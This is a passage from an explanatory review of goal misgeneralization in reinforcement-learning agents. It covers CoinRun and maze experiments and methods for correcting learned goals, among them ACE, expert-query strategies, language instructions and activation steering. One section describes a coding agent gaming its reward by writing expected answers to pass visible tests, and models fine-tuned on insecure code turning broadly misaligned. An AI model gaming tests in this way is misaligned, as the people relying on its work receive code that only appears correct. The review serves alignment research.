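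Each group would need many training runs, since the random seed alone can change an agent's goal. If none of 20 runs with varied physics and a fixed coin produced an agent that goes for the coin, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such runs would, because $0.86^{20}\approx0.05$. With only three runs, that limit would rise to 63%.

### How broader training could still correct the goal

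Varying many things at once may distinguish the goals by chance, even if nobody has thought of the proxy. Suppose designers build 1,000 kinds of training environment, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of distinguishing the goals. The probability that at least one does is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$. But the expected share of distinguishing environments is only 0.1%, and domain randomization needed roughly 1% to 10% in the grid worlds. Regret-based training worked with much smaller shares, so combining breadth with an adversary works better than using either alone.

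The assumption of independence matters because environments built by the same people for the same purpose tend to share features. The agent that followed the anti-expert had trained in a huge variety of worlds, but its partner was reliable in all of them. Adding more worlds with a reliable partner would still have had no chance of separating the goals.

Adversarial training is therefore risky for an engineer who doesn't know whether the available levels include a distinguishing one. If they do, a capable adversary may find it and correct the goal. If they don't, the adversary can improve only the agent's skill. Suppose the goal is wrong with probability 0.5, still with $B=1$, $H=5$ and $A=0$. An ordinary agent that completes its goal half the time has an expected value of $-1$. If adversarial training raises its success rate to 0.8 but never corrects the goal, the expected value falls to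 $-1.6$. If the adversary has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong goal, the expected value is $-0.4$. Adversarial training has the higher expected value only when that chance is above 25%.

With these invented numbers, adversarial training is worthwhile even if it usually fails to correct the goal. But the engineer could also deploy neither agent, which has a value of 0 and is better than deploying either one.

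### Language models trained in many environments

Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, for example on large collections of programming tasks. The argument from equal returns applies to these models too, since it doesn't depend on the type of network. Suppose an agent works with many programming languages, tools and file layouts, and earns a reward when its program does what the user asked. In every training task, the agent can see a set of tests, and only a correct program passes all of them. "Do what the user asked" and "make the visible tests pass" then earn the same reward. More languages and tools would make the agent more skilled without separating these goals. A task with incomplete visible tests and a thorough hidden check would separate them.

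Deciding whether a real case is goal misgeneralization requires checking whether the training reward was correct and whether the unwanted behaviour scores badly on it. If the reward had depended only on the visible tests, an agent that wrote the expected answers directly into its program would have scored well, so the reward would be at fault. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits weaknesses in an evaluation, from failing to generalize beyond the supplied tests. It treats both as gaps between the true objective and a learning proxy, in which it includes the training data as well as the loss function.

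Some of the best-known cases in language models don't clearly pass both tests. Betley and others (2026), whom Brown and Young cite, fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code, and the models then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This shows that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned much more broadly. But the training examples were themselves bad, so it doesn't show a correct reward producing a wrong goal.

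| Case | Was the training signal correct? | Does the behaviour score badly on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher asks a needless question | Yes, in the ten examples | Yes |
| InstructGPT gives advice on stealing | Unclear | Unclear |
| A model trained on insecure code gives harmful answers | No | The examples didn't cover it |
| A coding agent writes in the expected answers, when the reward depends only on visible tests | No | No |

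Gopher is the clearest example here of a wrong goal, but it involved no reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the InstructGPT case as a speculative, larger-scale example.

Language models may also differ from the maze agents in their inductive bias. A model trained on a lot of text has learned something about what people usually want from a program, and might adopt the intended goal even if no training task requires it. It might also start with proxy goals of its own. Brown and Young found that maze agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training. But their agents were image networks with 4.8 million parameters that learned to reach one or two objects, so for language models this is at most a hypothesis.

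The two-by-two test would carry over fairly directly to coding agents. Some agents would train with few languages and tools and others with many, and half of each group would sometimes see incomplete tests. A thorough hidden check would always decide the reward. If variety improves only skill, the agents that trained with many tools but always saw complete tests would be best at passing incomplete tests with programs that don't do what the user asked.

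## Other ways to tell an agent which goal was meant

If "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every available training level, information about which goal was meant has to come from somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention agents that ask an expert. Other researchers have tried using unlabelled pictures of the new levels, written instructions, and direct changes to the network.

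### Looking at new levels without a reward

ACE, the method that Armstrong and colleagues tried on CoinRun, is short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation and works in five steps:

1. The agent trains in ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and learns which situations bring a reward. It represents each situation by the last two frames and a marker for the action.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward there.
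3. ACE compares these images with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, one rewarded reaching the end and the other rewarded touching the coin.
4. A person looks at two images, one that scores high on each candidate, and picks the one that shows the intended result.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

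Armstrong and colleagues place ACE among "diversification" methods, which look for several explanations of the same data. One such method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs and penalizes them for giving overlapping information about unlabelled examples. The following table shows how this could help in CoinRun.

| Image | Where it occurs | Score for "touching the coin" | Score for "at the end" |
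|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin at the end | Training, rewarded | 1 | 1 |
| Running through the middle, no coin | Training, unrewarded | 0 | 0 |
| Touching a coin in the middle | New levels only | 1 | 0 |
| At the end, no coin | New levels only | 0 | 1 |

Both scores fit the training images perfectly. The new images show that the coin and the end can be in different places, so a method that looks for disagreement between the scores can find it. But the images don't show whether the designers care about the coin or the end, so a person has to choose in step 4.

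Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agents in 50,000 levels with moved coins:

| Agent | Information about the reward in new levels | Coin rate | Points above the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy that moves right | None | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | None | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | One choice between two images | 71.70% | 16.20 |

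Armstrong and colleagues claim to use no new reward information in the new environment, but this is more accurate for the 65.42% result than for the 71.70% result. A choice between two images provides very little information, but it is exactly the information that the training reward lacked. They intend a later version of the agent to make the choice itself, though it isn't obvious what the agent could base it on, other than a bias towards one of the candidates.

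In both ACE results, the agent had already seen levels of the new kind before the test, so neither is zero-shot. Step 5 trains it on distinguishing levels with a learned reward in place of the true one. ACE could therefore help when engineers can visit the new levels but can't score what happens there. It doesn't help if nobody can produce such levels before deployment.

Some of the improvement might come from the extra practice, since Armstrong and colleagues did not give the standard agent another 100,000 steps in the new levels. This probably isn't the main reason, because 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million. The ACE agent also turned back for the coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping at the right-hand wall. Still, it missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without the score of an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, it's hard to tell how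 many of those coins the ACE agent could have reached.

ACE has one published success, in CoinRun, a game with two obvious candidate goals. If the true goal isn't among the candidates, a person can only pick the better of two wrong ones. Armstrong and colleagues expect the method to scale to goal misgeneralization in general, but this one result gives little support for that.

### Trying to satisfy both candidates

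The agent that scored 65.42% is what Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent". It maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards, so it has a reason to get the coin and to reach the end. With weights $p$ and $1-p$, the general objective is

$$\max_\pi\;p\,V^{\text{coin}}(\pi)+(1-p)\,V^{\text{end}}(\pi)$$

The prudent agent uses $p=\tfrac12$.

Suppose each candidate gives a reward of 1, and the coin lies halfway along the level. Touching the coin ends the episode, so the order matters. Ignoring discounting and accidents, the agent has three plans:

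| Plan | Coin reward | End reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin on the way | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Run to the end and stay there | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jump over the coin, reach the end, come back for the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third plan satisfies both goals, so the agent doesn't need to know which one the designers meant.

No policy can do this if the coin fills the only passage, because touching it ends the episode before the agent reaches the end. The same is true if the route to the end includes a drop that the agent can't climb back up. In either case the agent must choose, and each choice averages 0.5. Weighting the candidates by how well they fit the training data doesn't break the tie, because both fit equally well.

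Even when a plan satisfies both goals, it can cost something. Suppose the agent is standing beside the coin and survives the run to the end with probability $s$ and the way back with probability $b$. Taking the coin immediately has an average reward of $\tfrac12$, while going to the end first has an average of $\tfrac12(s+sb)$. The agent goes to the end first when

$$s(1+b)>1$$

If $s=b=0.7$, the left-hand side is 1.19, so the agent goes. It then gets the coin only 49% of the time, although it could have had the coin for certain. This kind of loss may explain why the prudent agent found fewer coins than the agent with a human's choice, but the published rates don't break the difference down.

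Hedging also protects only against the candidate goals that designers list. In the earlier example with something fragile at the end, arriving there reduces the reward by 5. An agent that satisfies both candidates would get the coin and reach the end, for a total of $1-5=-4$. Caution could keep the agent away from the end only if designers included a third candidate, on which reaching the end is bad.

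An agent with an explicit list of candidate goals can recognize when they call for incompatible actions, and it should then ask someone which goal was meant. The ordinary CoinRun agent has no such list, so its developers have to find another signal for when it needs help.

### Asking an expert

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second agent, the expert, on levels with moved coins. In 1,000 new levels, the first agent could ask for help at any time step, and the expert's action then replaced its own for that step. The researchers didn't penalize the agent for asking. They measured how often it got the coin at each rate of asking.

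Their first methods asked for help when the agent was unsure what to do. A policy gives each action a probability, and one measure of uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy is low when one action has nearly all the probability. The other measures used the probability or raw score that the network gave either to the most probable action or to the action it picked. The researchers set the thresholds using training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever the probability of its most probable action was among the lowest 20% of values from training, which led it to ask in about 20% of steps.

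All five measures did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin. It mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall, after it had already made its mistake. In CoinRun the expert can often lead it back, but other mistakes can't be undone.

An agent's uncertainty about its actions is a poor sign that it has learned the wrong goal. Suppose the policy gives "jump right" a probability of 0.95 on an ordinary ledge, and 0.95 again when the ledge has a coin on it. The entropy is the same, although only the second situation is new. The agent is confident because it has learned to keep moving right, and the coin doesn't affect that. Its confidence may drop at the wall, where none of its usual actions ends the episode. Training that makes the agent more skilful could make uncertainty an even poorer sign, because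 the agent would be uncertain less often.

Trinh and colleagues therefore tried to detect unfamiliar observations instead. Their detector, Deep SVDD, is a second network that maps each familiar observation to a point and learns to fit these points inside the smallest possible sphere. The further a new observation lands from the centre, the more unfamiliar the detector rates it. Applied to the raw screen, the detector did only slightly better than the measures of uncertainty. The coin takes up few pixels, and backgrounds and monsters account for much more of the variation between images. The detector worked better on the output of the agent's second-to-last layer, but the researchers found no connection between the coin's appearance and the requests for help.

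Asking at random did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread throughout the level instead of bunching at the end. If an agent asks in 10% of steps and takes 20 steps to approach and pass the coin, the probability that it asks at least once in those steps is $1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$. One correct action may not be enough, but an agent that asks only at the wall receives none near the coin.

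### Whether the agent has noticed the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to find out how much better a request strategy could be. At every step, each controller chose whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. One received the screen as input, and the other received only the output of the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than random requests, and also better than the expert alone.

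| What the controller saw | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal output | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that saw the screen had learned to ask about coins, while the other tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all, so no detector that relies on it could identify a misplaced coin.

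This fits the earlier finding that the CoinRun critic barely responded to the coin, but it isn't conclusive. The second controller also learned by PPO and found a proxy that worked well, so it might have ignored a faint trace of the coin in the internal output. An earlier layer of the network might also contain information that the second-to-last layer has lost.

The expert was trained on levels with moved coins, which developers are supposed to lack. The expert stands in for a person who knows what the designers want, and a person can be slow, expensive or wrong. An agent can also learn to trust its adviser too much, as Shah and colleagues found with the agent that followed an anti-expert.

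A larger follow-up, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, covers 19 environments and charges the agent for help. When the expert acts, the reward at that step becomes

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about nothing. The researchers compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask, and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, with a well-chosen frequency, again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures of action uncertainty significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

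The agent has no access to the expert before the test, so its developers have to choose a strategy for asking the expert for help by simulating the situation. Danesh and colleagues have the trained agent act as the expert and a weaker agent, trained on few levels, ask it for help. They run this simulation in training levels and keep the strategy that scores best. The developers must also know roughly how badly the trained agent will do in the new levels. Methods that used this simulation performed best in 14 environments. In two notable cases, including CoinRun, choosing the strategy by true test performance would have helped considerably more.

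The rehearsal is better suited to missing skills than to wrong goals. The weaker agent fails in rehearsal because it has had too little practice, and its "expert" has the same wrong goal the developers want to detect. If the coin is at the end of every training level, a strategy can score perfectly without asking about a coin. The benchmark's CoinRun example also changes the difficulty between training and test, which mainly tests skill. Its results therefore show that knowing when to ask is hard in general, but are weaker evidence on whether asking corrects a wrong goal.

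One result bears on Trinh and colleagues' explanation. In 15 environments, controllers trained with access to the test conditions did better when they saw the raw observations than when they saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Agents trained to work alone evidently don't learn to represent what they don't know in a very useful way.

### Describing the goal in words

An agent can be given its goal in words, such as "get the coin", because a reward of 10 doesn't identify what earned it. Starace explored this in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023). The policy receives an instruction $z$ along with the state and chooses actions according to $\pi(a\mid s,z)$. The code includes BabyAI, a grid world for agents that follow instructions, and one of the demonstrations uses the instruction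 "go to the key". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the approach as an attempt to influence the agent's inductive bias.

That description fits because an instruction doesn't by itself change which policies earn the most reward. If the agent sees "get the coin" in every training level, it can ignore the words. Suppose the designers add tasks such as "get the gem" and "get the key", with gems and keys in random places, but keep the coin at the end of every level. One policy might learn to find whatever object the sentence names. Another might learn to find gems and keys but run right whenever it reads "coin". Both earn full reward in training, but only the first finds the coin if it is moved. The designers can hope that one rule for all sentences is easier to learn than an exception for coins, which becomes more plausible as the number of objects grows.

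The agent also has to connect the word "coin" with the object instead of its location. A network already trained on pictures and words elsewhere might make this connection. But if a network learns the word only in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level, "the end" fits its training just as well.

Evidence from related work is mixed. Dorn and colleagues could specify some of the goals explicitly, but the agents they trained still pursued a mixture of goals. He and Myers (2023) point out in *Goal representations for instruction following* that training robots to imitate actions described in language requires people to label every example, and that the resulting policies generalize poorly to new scenes and behaviours. Even when an instruction states the goal perfectly, a policy can fail in a new setting because it never learned to act on that instruction there.

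*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* is more optimistic about programs built around language models. It argues that these agents help with goal misgeneralization because they plan from beliefs and desires that people can interpret in everyday terms. Reading an agent's stated goal is easier than inferring a goal from a maze. But the language model that interprets the words is also trained, and it can misread what its user wants. Gopher, for example, asked needless questions after ten correct examples.

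Information about the goal could come from earlier training instead of words. Brown and Young use the whole sequence of training stages to predict an agent's later goal, and tested more than 100 such sequences. For example, designers might first reward an agent for touching coins in empty rooms, then train it on platform levels with the coin at the end. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first stage, so this agent might keep some preference for coins. But the empty rooms would be simple distinguishing levels, so this approach only helps designers who can build simple distinguishing levels but not realistic ones.

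### Changing the goal inside the network

Mini and colleagues tried to redirect a trained mouse without further training by editing the channels that track cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step of moving straight towards the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a pause or detour only about 1.3% of the time, though it may still get there less directly.

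The researchers also built a "cheese vector" from two runs of the network on the same maze, one with cheese and one without. If $h$ stands for the numbers in a middle layer, the change is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{with cheese}}-h_{\text{without cheese}})$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the cheese's contribution, and setting $\alpha=1$ adds that contribution a second time. They built a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was further up. They then checked 100 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

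| Change | Effect on the mouse's choice |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

Both changes that worked favour the wrong goal. Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector should have corrected it, but neither did. Mini and colleagues were surprised that subtracting the top-right vector didn't help. They could direct the mouse to a place they chose, but found no way to make it seek cheese more strongly wherever the cheese was.

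In this method, the information about which goal was meant comes from people who can recognize the network's representation of the intended object. Mini and colleagues found the eleven channels by looking at how the activations changed when they moved the cheese, so they needed distinguishing mazes for this analysis, though not for training. They also needed a network that represents cheese, which theirs did, probably because the cheese had moved around a little during training. Similar methods can steer language models by adding vectors to their activations, but they have the same requirement. If Trinh and colleagues are right about the CoinRun agent, its network might not contain a representation of the coin that an engineer could strengthen.
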